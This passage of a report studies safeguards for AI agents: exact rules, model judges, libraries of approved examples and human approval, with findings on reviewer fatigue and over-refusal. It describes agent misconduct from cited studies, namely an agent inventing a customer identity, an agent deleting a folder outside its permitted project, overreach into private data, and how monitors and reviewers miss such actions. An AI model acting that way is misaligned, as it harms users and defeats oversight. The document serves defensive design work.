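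When the researchers put detailed rules in the prompt, all three models they tested became less helpful with harmless requests. The researchers suggest that the rules made the models too sensitive to alarming words, such as "eliminate" in a question about eliminating jobs at a company. Similarly, a rule that blocks every command containing "delete" would block harmless commands too.

Cases also worked better than detailed rules in training. After fine-tuning on reasoning from cases, LLaMA-3-8B complied with 30.5% of harmful requests under one type of attack. It complied with 38.0% after fine-tuning on reasoning from detailed rules and 44.4% with no additional training. On a second model, Deepthought-8B, cases worked only slightly better than detailed rules.

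The effect on over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, was small and depended on the training method. Plain fine-tuning on cases made both models refuse more harmless requests. With reinforcement learning, which rewarded refusals of harmful requests only if the model gave its reasoning, the share of harmless requests answered rose from 88.0% to 89.1% for LLaMA and from 88.8% to 91.2% for Deepthought. This gives some support to showing cases to a model judge, but none to matching by similarity.

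### How checking affects the agent's work

A check that stops bad actions may also prevent the agent from finishing its task. Two studies measured this for exact checks and model judges, but neither tested a check that compares proposed actions with stored examples.

Vyas and Mercangöz (2026), in *OperAItor*, used a simulated chemical plant. The agent responds to faults by, for example, starting a spare pump or reducing the plant's throughput. It does retrieve information about equipment and procedures, but only to help it propose an action. Without an agent, 18 of the 20 fault scenarios ended with the plant stopping. With the small model GPT-5 nano as the agent, the five ways of checking its actions gave these results:

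| Check before an action | Plant stops | Saving compared with no agent |
|---|---|---|
| Valid command only | 9 | $179,000 |
| Model judge | 11 | $135,000 |
| Simulation of the next 30 minutes | 5 | $260,000 |
| Exact checks | 5 | $259,000 |
| Exact checks and simulation | 6 | $237,000 |

The exact checks required the agent to cite real plant measurements, name the hazard it was addressing, follow the relevant procedures and have authority for the action in the current operating mode. Unlike these checks, the simulation predicted whether the action would work, but it used a perfect copy of the simulated plant, which no real operator has. In four scenarios, none of the single actions the researchers tested led to a successful recovery, so five stops may be close to the best possible result.

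The model judge was a second call to the same small model, so it may well have shared the agent's mistakes. A leading current model would probably do better. With the even weaker Llama 3.2 3B, under a somewhat different procedure, exact checks cut the number of stops from 13 to 7, while the judge raised it to 15. Each combination ran only once per scenario, so differences of one or two stops could be chance.

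The plant also shows that holding an action isn't always safe, because a failing pump may not be able to wait for a person the way a refund can. If the exact checks rejected four proposals in a row, the agent took no new action, which usually ended in a stop.

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open models in 2,970 simulated customer-service conversations about flights and online orders. In some conversations the agent acted directly, while in others the same model also served as a verifier that could reject an action and explain why. In one setting, the verifier intercepted 94% of the proposed actions that broke the rules.

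Checking nevertheless barely changed overall success, and the agent completed a task without breaking any rule in at most 5.3% of conversations in any setting. The agent seldom found an acceptable alternative after a rejection, and checking increased the amount of text the models processed to between 2.0 and 2.8 times the original. After three rejections in a row, the software let the agent's last proposal through, but this happened in only 28 conversations. The verifier must therefore have approved most of the violations in completed tasks, despite the high interception rate.

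Many of the violations involved invented identities. In one conversation, the customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the simulated shop accepted the lookup. Sah and colleagues propose an exact rule that would reject any identifier the agent had not obtained from an earlier tool result. A similarity check would be a poor substitute, because a lookup with an invented name closely resembles one with a real name.

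Exact rules need reliable facts too. Hong and colleagues' airline check takes the customer's identifier from the agent and compares it with the ticket owner's. An agent that had already seen the owner's identifier could supply that one instead, so taking the identifier from the customer's login would be safer.

The agents in Hong and colleagues' tests appeared to recover from blocked actions much better than those in *The Verifier Tax*. Hong's agents used stronger models and received errors from exact checks instead of criticism from a model. Either difference could explain the result, and no experiment has separated their effects.

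Neither rules nor examples can stop an action that never reaches the check, as in the PocketOS deletion. *guardscope* tested this with 15 fixed actions. In one set-up, with checks inside the agent's software and at a gateway to its tools, all seven tool calls reached a check. The other eight actions, which included writing files and opening network connections directly, ran unchecked.

### Hard limits first, then examples, then a person

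The shop doesn't have to choose between rules and examples. It could write exact rules for its firmest limits and use the library for actions within them:

Run a only if it breaks no hard limit and matches an approved example. Otherwise, ask a person.

Unlike the strict design, this one includes rules that no approval can override, like ConLeash's prohibitions. No experiment has tested this order with a library of permitted actions in the middle. There is better evidence for putting exact checks first. Hong and colleagues recommend using exact checks wherever possible and keeping model judgment for the important requirements that those checks can't cover.

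Yang's results support that advice for familiar actions. The rules were applied first, and a model judge could then only make the verdict stricter. This raised accuracy on the 630 familiar actions from 95.4% to 98.3% and cut the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.1% to 0.9%, without flagging more safe ones. On the unfamiliar actions, however, accuracy was about 78% with the rules first and 85% with the judge alone, because the judge could not undo the rules' false alarms.

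The shop should therefore set only a few hard limits, and only ones it is sure of. "Never refund more than the customer paid" is a good one, since the shop knows the price and wants no exceptions. "Hold any request that mentions a lawyer" is only a guess about what looks suspicious, and it would hold requests from many honest customers.

Approving a new example can let the agent do more, but only within the hard limits, and adding another limit can only restrict it. If the limits are 100 dollars per refund and 1,000 dollars a day in total, a careless approval can't cost the shop more than 1,000 dollars a day in refunds, however badly the similarity search performs.

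Hard limits can also reduce the number of acceptable actions that wait for a person. In the invented test with 900 acceptable and 100 unacceptable actions, a threshold of 0.90 held 135 acceptable actions and let 5 unacceptable ones run. A threshold of 0.85 held only 45 acceptable actions but let 20 unacceptable ones run. Suppose 16 of those 20 had the wrong amount or card, and hard limits stopped all 16 without holding any acceptable actions. Then only 4 unacceptable actions would run at 0.85, and 90 fewer acceptable ones would wait than at 0.90.

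The software should record why each remaining action needs a person. A staff member can decide on an ordinary refund that doesn't resemble any example in the library. If a refund breaks a hard limit, only someone with the authority to change that limit should be able to release it.

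## What happens when nothing matches: asking a person

A failed match shows only that the library contains no approved example close enough to the proposed action. The action could be a sensible refund for a problem no customer has had before, or it could be theft, so in the strict design a person has to find out which.

### Run, ask or refuse

Hossain and colleagues build this distinction into their monitor, which tracks where an agent's files came from. It returns "violation" if an action would break the user's restrictions and "unknown" if the record of earlier steps is too incomplete to tell. In the version they tested, the software blocks the action in both cases. This is cautious, but a person could settle many of the unknown cases by looking up the missing facts.

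In the strict design, the software either runs an action or asks a person. Letting it refuse actions too would spare people from reviewing obviously unacceptable ones, such as emailing the whole customer list to a stranger. A library of approved actions can't identify these, because actions that are merely unusual also fail to match. To refuse automatically, the software also needs hard limits, examples of refused actions or a model's judgement.

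*SAFETY SENTRY* relies on the judgement of a small language model fine-tuned on 7,767 proposed actions, half of them from working copies of business software such as ticketing systems and medical records. The researchers used fourteen patterns to label each action "execute", "ask" or "refuse". Simple searches and limited changes are labelled "execute". The label is "ask" if, for example, a payment has no amount, two files fit the description or someone's permission is reported second-hand. Leaking data, destroying audit records and stealing credentials are labelled "refuse", whatever the user wants.

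The model gives each answer a probability: p_E for execute, p_A for ask and p_R for refuse. With a threshold τ, the rule is:

The system refuses the action if p_R is at least as large as both p_E and p_A. Otherwise, it runs the action if p_E / (p_E + p_A) ≥ τ, and asks a person if not.

Raising τ sends more actions to a person but never overturns a refusal. With τ at 0.68, *SAFETY SENTRY* reports that its model gave the right answer for 91.02% of 1,436 test actions. The model asked needlessly about 5.05% of the actions that should have run, and ran 4.96% of those it should have asked about. Claude Opus 4.7, without special training, was right 72.70% of the time. A low rate of needless questions means little by itself, since DeepSeek-V3 asked needlessly about only 3.70% of actions but ran 57.79% of those it should have asked about.

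The fine-tuned model had an advantage in this comparison because it learned from actions labelled in the same way as the test. On an email service it had not seen in training, its accuracy fell to 85.35%, and it needlessly asked a person in 16.49% of the cases where the action should have run. It was still more accurate than Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 80.81%.

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler way to decide when to ask. Magentic-UI is a Microsoft research prototype of an agent that browses the web, writes code and handles files. Its developers mark each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. The agent needs approval to upload a file, which is always irreversible, but not to scroll a page, which never is. Clicking a button may be irreversible, so a language model checks each click to determine whether it needs approval.

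Twelve people tried the system for an hour each. Several wanted to approve payments, emails and subscriptions, but six saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping cart. Four wanted a third answer besides yes and no. Shop staff may well want one too, for instance to approve a refund but change the amount.

Magentic-UI sends an action to a person if it might do lasting harm, whereas the strict design does so if the action is new. The strict design would therefore stop a harmless search that nobody had approved, but run a large payment without review if it matched an approved example. The shop could reduce the number of requests by letting certain harmless actions run without a match. It would have to choose them carefully. "Reversible" is a poor guide for actions that read data, because nobody can undo an agent's viewing of a customer's bank details.

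### The number of requests

If 12% of an agent's actions have no match, as in the Good–Turing example, 1,000 actions a day produce 120 requests. At 30 seconds each, the requests take an hour of someone's attention. Spread over an eight-hour day, they interrupt that person every four minutes.

This assumes that the check matches every action of a kind that the library contains. A tighter threshold will miss some of them. Let N be the number of actions, u the share whose kind is not in the library, and h the share of the rest that the threshold fails to match:

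requests = N × (u + (1 − u)h)

| Known kinds of action that fail to match (h) | Requests per 1,000 actions | Time at 30 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 120 | 1 hour |
| 10% | 208 | 1 hour 44 minutes |
| 30% | 384 | 3 hours 12 minutes |

A tighter threshold can even let more bad actions through if it tires the reviewer. The number of bad actions stopped is roughly the number held multiplied by the share of those that the reviewer catches. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose ten of the 1,000 actions are bad. With a loose threshold, the check holds nine of them among 120 requests, and an alert reviewer catches 80%, or about seven. With a tight threshold, the check holds all ten among 384 requests, but a tired reviewer catches only 60%, or six. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a paper on tired reviewers of coding agents, models the same problem with 125 actions and simulated reviewers,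 and proposes studying real reviewers next.

### How carefully people approve

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accept 93% of its permission prompts. The company's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't by itself prove that reviewers are inattentive. If 120 requests include ten bad ones, a reviewer who decides every case correctly approves 110 of them, or 92%. Anthropic acknowledges that most of its prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, but this doesn't show whether they miss dangerous commands, because a plan gives people far more to disagree with.

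A better test is to insert a request that is known to be bad. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some of that drop may be because people who approve everything quickly see more prompts. The testers also had none of their own work at stake, so developers at their jobs may be more careful. Even so, 13.6% is very low for a safeguard of last resort.

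Auto mode, in which a model approves or blocks commands instead of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic has an interest in this result because it made auto mode the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026, but the gap is very large. If the gap holds elsewhere, a person is not necessarily a safer fallback than a model.

A model may still miss actions that are generally harmless but that nobody has authorized. Li and colleagues replayed their 50 recorded work sessions through an earlier version of auto mode, which stopped only 6 of the 291 tool calls that went beyond an earlier approval. ConLeash had caught nearly all of them. In one session, the user had given permission for one project, but the agent deleted a folder in another. Auto mode allowed this as an ordinary file operation. A shop could reasonably use a model to screen held actions for danger and leave questions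 of permission to staff.

What the request shows also matters. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four displays:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension questions right | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
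| Exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Call details, user's restrictions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

The fullest displays roughly doubled the time per decision, so better review adds to reviewers' workload. Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. It is unclear whether arranging those facts helped further, because the adjusted 95% interval runs from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 more. Half of the requests were unsafe, so the volunteers also had more reason to stay alert than someone who sees one bad refund in a dozen.

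Uninformative requests contribute to real accidents too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that the user's review, or the lack of it, played a part in 105. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

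When a refund is held for review, the most useful display would probably show the closest approved example beside the proposed refund and mark the differences. A note such as "This refund goes to a card that the customer didn't use for the order" gives the reviewer a specific fact to check, which a similarity score alone doesn't. Nobody seems to have tested such a display.

### Letting people limit or avoid the questions

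People who face too many requests look for a way to turn them off. Before their user study of ConLeash, Li and colleagues asked the 16 participants how they handled prompts. Thirteen said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them, and only three said they read them carefully.

Each participant then did three tasks with ConLeash and three with ordinary permission prompts. Participants granted lasting permissions more readily when they could limit the scope. ConLeash allowed 41.9% of tool calls without asking because an earlier consent already covered them. This is encouraging for a library of approved examples, which also depends on people granting lasting permissions. But the study didn't measure whether participants set the right limits.

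In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested broader rules that people write in advance. The 113 participants, none of them from the software industry, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven were overreach: they went beyond the assigned task, such as by reading private messages or announcing the user's trip in public. One group was asked to approve each action. For a second group, a model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten, including all the overreach, to the participant. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

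| | Approve every action | Model screens first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests per participant | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach requests approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The rules blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than requiring approval for every action did, with a 95% interval from 8 to 32 points. The difference from model screening was smaller and was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of requests but did not reliably save time.

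Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them later. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran in this group, 133 ran because the participant approved them when asked. We can't tell from Yan's experiment why this group approved so readily. People may relax once they have set some rules, but the simulation also had no real money or data at stake.

The strict design asks a person about every unmatched action, so it has the same weakness as an "ask" rule, which protects the shop only if the person sometimes says no. Every action in the test that involved private information was overreach, so a "never" rule would have been more effective for that category, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask".

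### Approval that requires understanding

In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, a short talk from December 2023, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman proposed a much more demanding kind of approval. He suggested that AI systems should ask a person before any consequential action, such as a large transaction or firing someone. The person would have to understand the reasons for the action and its pros and cons, not just press "Okay", so the system might have to teach them the background and even quiz them.

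Schulman had in mind a future where AI systems could run whole companies. He wanted the model to enforce the limit on itself, whereas the check enforces it from outside. But his idea addresses the weakness in the approval experiments, where people could say yes without knowing what they were allowing.

He also raised the objection that there would be strong pressure to drop the requirement because it slows everything down. He thought a more serious problem was that regulators might come under pressure to keep AI systems out of jobs they could do well. He compared this with New York's subway conductors, whose jobs he attributed to union lobbying.

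For a shop, the delay is the more immediate difficulty. If explaining each case and asking a few questions took three minutes, 120 requests would take six hours. The shop would have time to apply Schulman's standard to only a few decisions, ideally those that affect many later actions. Someone could also understand a false explanation and pass the quiz, so the facts should come from the shop's records instead of the agent.

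### When an approval becomes an example

When a person approves a held refund, the software can also store it as a new approved example. Similar refunds then run without anyone being asked, so the library grows and the number of requests falls. However, one careless approval can also let many later actions run without review.

Suppose a fraudster gets the agent to propose ten refunds, one after another, to cards that don't belong to the customers. Let e be the chance that a reviewer wrongly approves one, and n the number of attempts. If every approval covers a single refund, en refunds go through on average, which is two out of ten if e is 20%. If every approval also enters the library, the first mistake releases all the refunds after it, provided that they match. The average becomes:

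n − (1 − e)(1 − (1 − e)ⁿ) / e

With the same numbers, 6.4 of the ten refunds go through. The shop loses more than three times as much, even though the reviewer's error rate hasn't changed. The strict design doesn't store refusals, so an agent can keep asking until someone says yes.

Existing products have a similar problem. Wang and colleagues found that 15 of 21 agent products ask for approval while the agent works. Users steadily widen what these agents may do by clicking "always allow", and the products have no systematic way to narrow those permissions again. In Claude Code, many users had written rules that let the agent run any Python program, which in practice allows almost anything. Claude Code's auto mode sets such rules aside and evaluates the commands itself.

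Model judges can also mistake one approval for consent to similar actions later. In an early Anthropic test, auto mode let through 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped its instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented, for example because the user had approved a similar action earlier.

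*Let the Agent Do It?*, which draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, advises against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since they may reflect fatigue. Software that adds an example after, say, five approvals could therefore give lasting permission for an action that someone approved only because they were tired. A run of such approvals is also the kind of systematic label error that is hardest to correct later.

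The most important safeguard is to keep "allow once" separate from "add to library". The two decisions differ in urgency as well as reach, since a customer is waiting for the refund but not for the library entry. The reviewer could therefore release the refund and, at most, nominate it as an example. Someone with more authority could review the nominations once a week, with enough time to apply something like Schulman's standard. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends a similar separation for refusals, between rejecting one action and ruling out a whole approach.

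If that second person must agree before an approval enters the library, fewer mistakes get in. In the example of ten fraudulent refunds, suppose the second reviewer also errs 20% of the time, independently of the first, and decides immediately. On average, wrong refunds then fall from 6.4 to 3.3. Real reviewers work from the same evidence and tend to make the same mistakes, so the benefit would be smaller. It would help if the second reviewer looked at the customer's ticket before seeing the first reviewer's decision.

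New examples should start with a narrow scope. Yan suggests that software could notice repeated approvals and propose a limited rule for the user to confirm, such as allowing messages to one recipient while still asking about new ones. Before anyone confirms a refund example, the software could check it against the refunds held last month and list those the example would have released. A reviewer who sees a refund to a stranger's card on that list can tighten the conditions without understanding similarity scores.

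An expiry date limits how long a mistake lasts, though some systems, such as ConLeash, can't express a permission like "allow for today". A limit on the number of uses also helps. If an example covers refunds of up to 40 dollars and lapses after 20 matches, the agent can refund at most 800 dollars under it before someone looks at it again.

The shop should also test its reviewers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends planting known errors to see whether people catch them, and checking if they disagree with the agent less often over time. The shop could plant two bad refunds a day among the 120 requests, with payment disabled for those two. After 50 working days it would have 100 results, enough for a rough estimate of how often its reviewers approve a bad refund. The paper also recommends choosing reviewers with relevant expertise and dropping productivity targets that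 discourage scrutiny.
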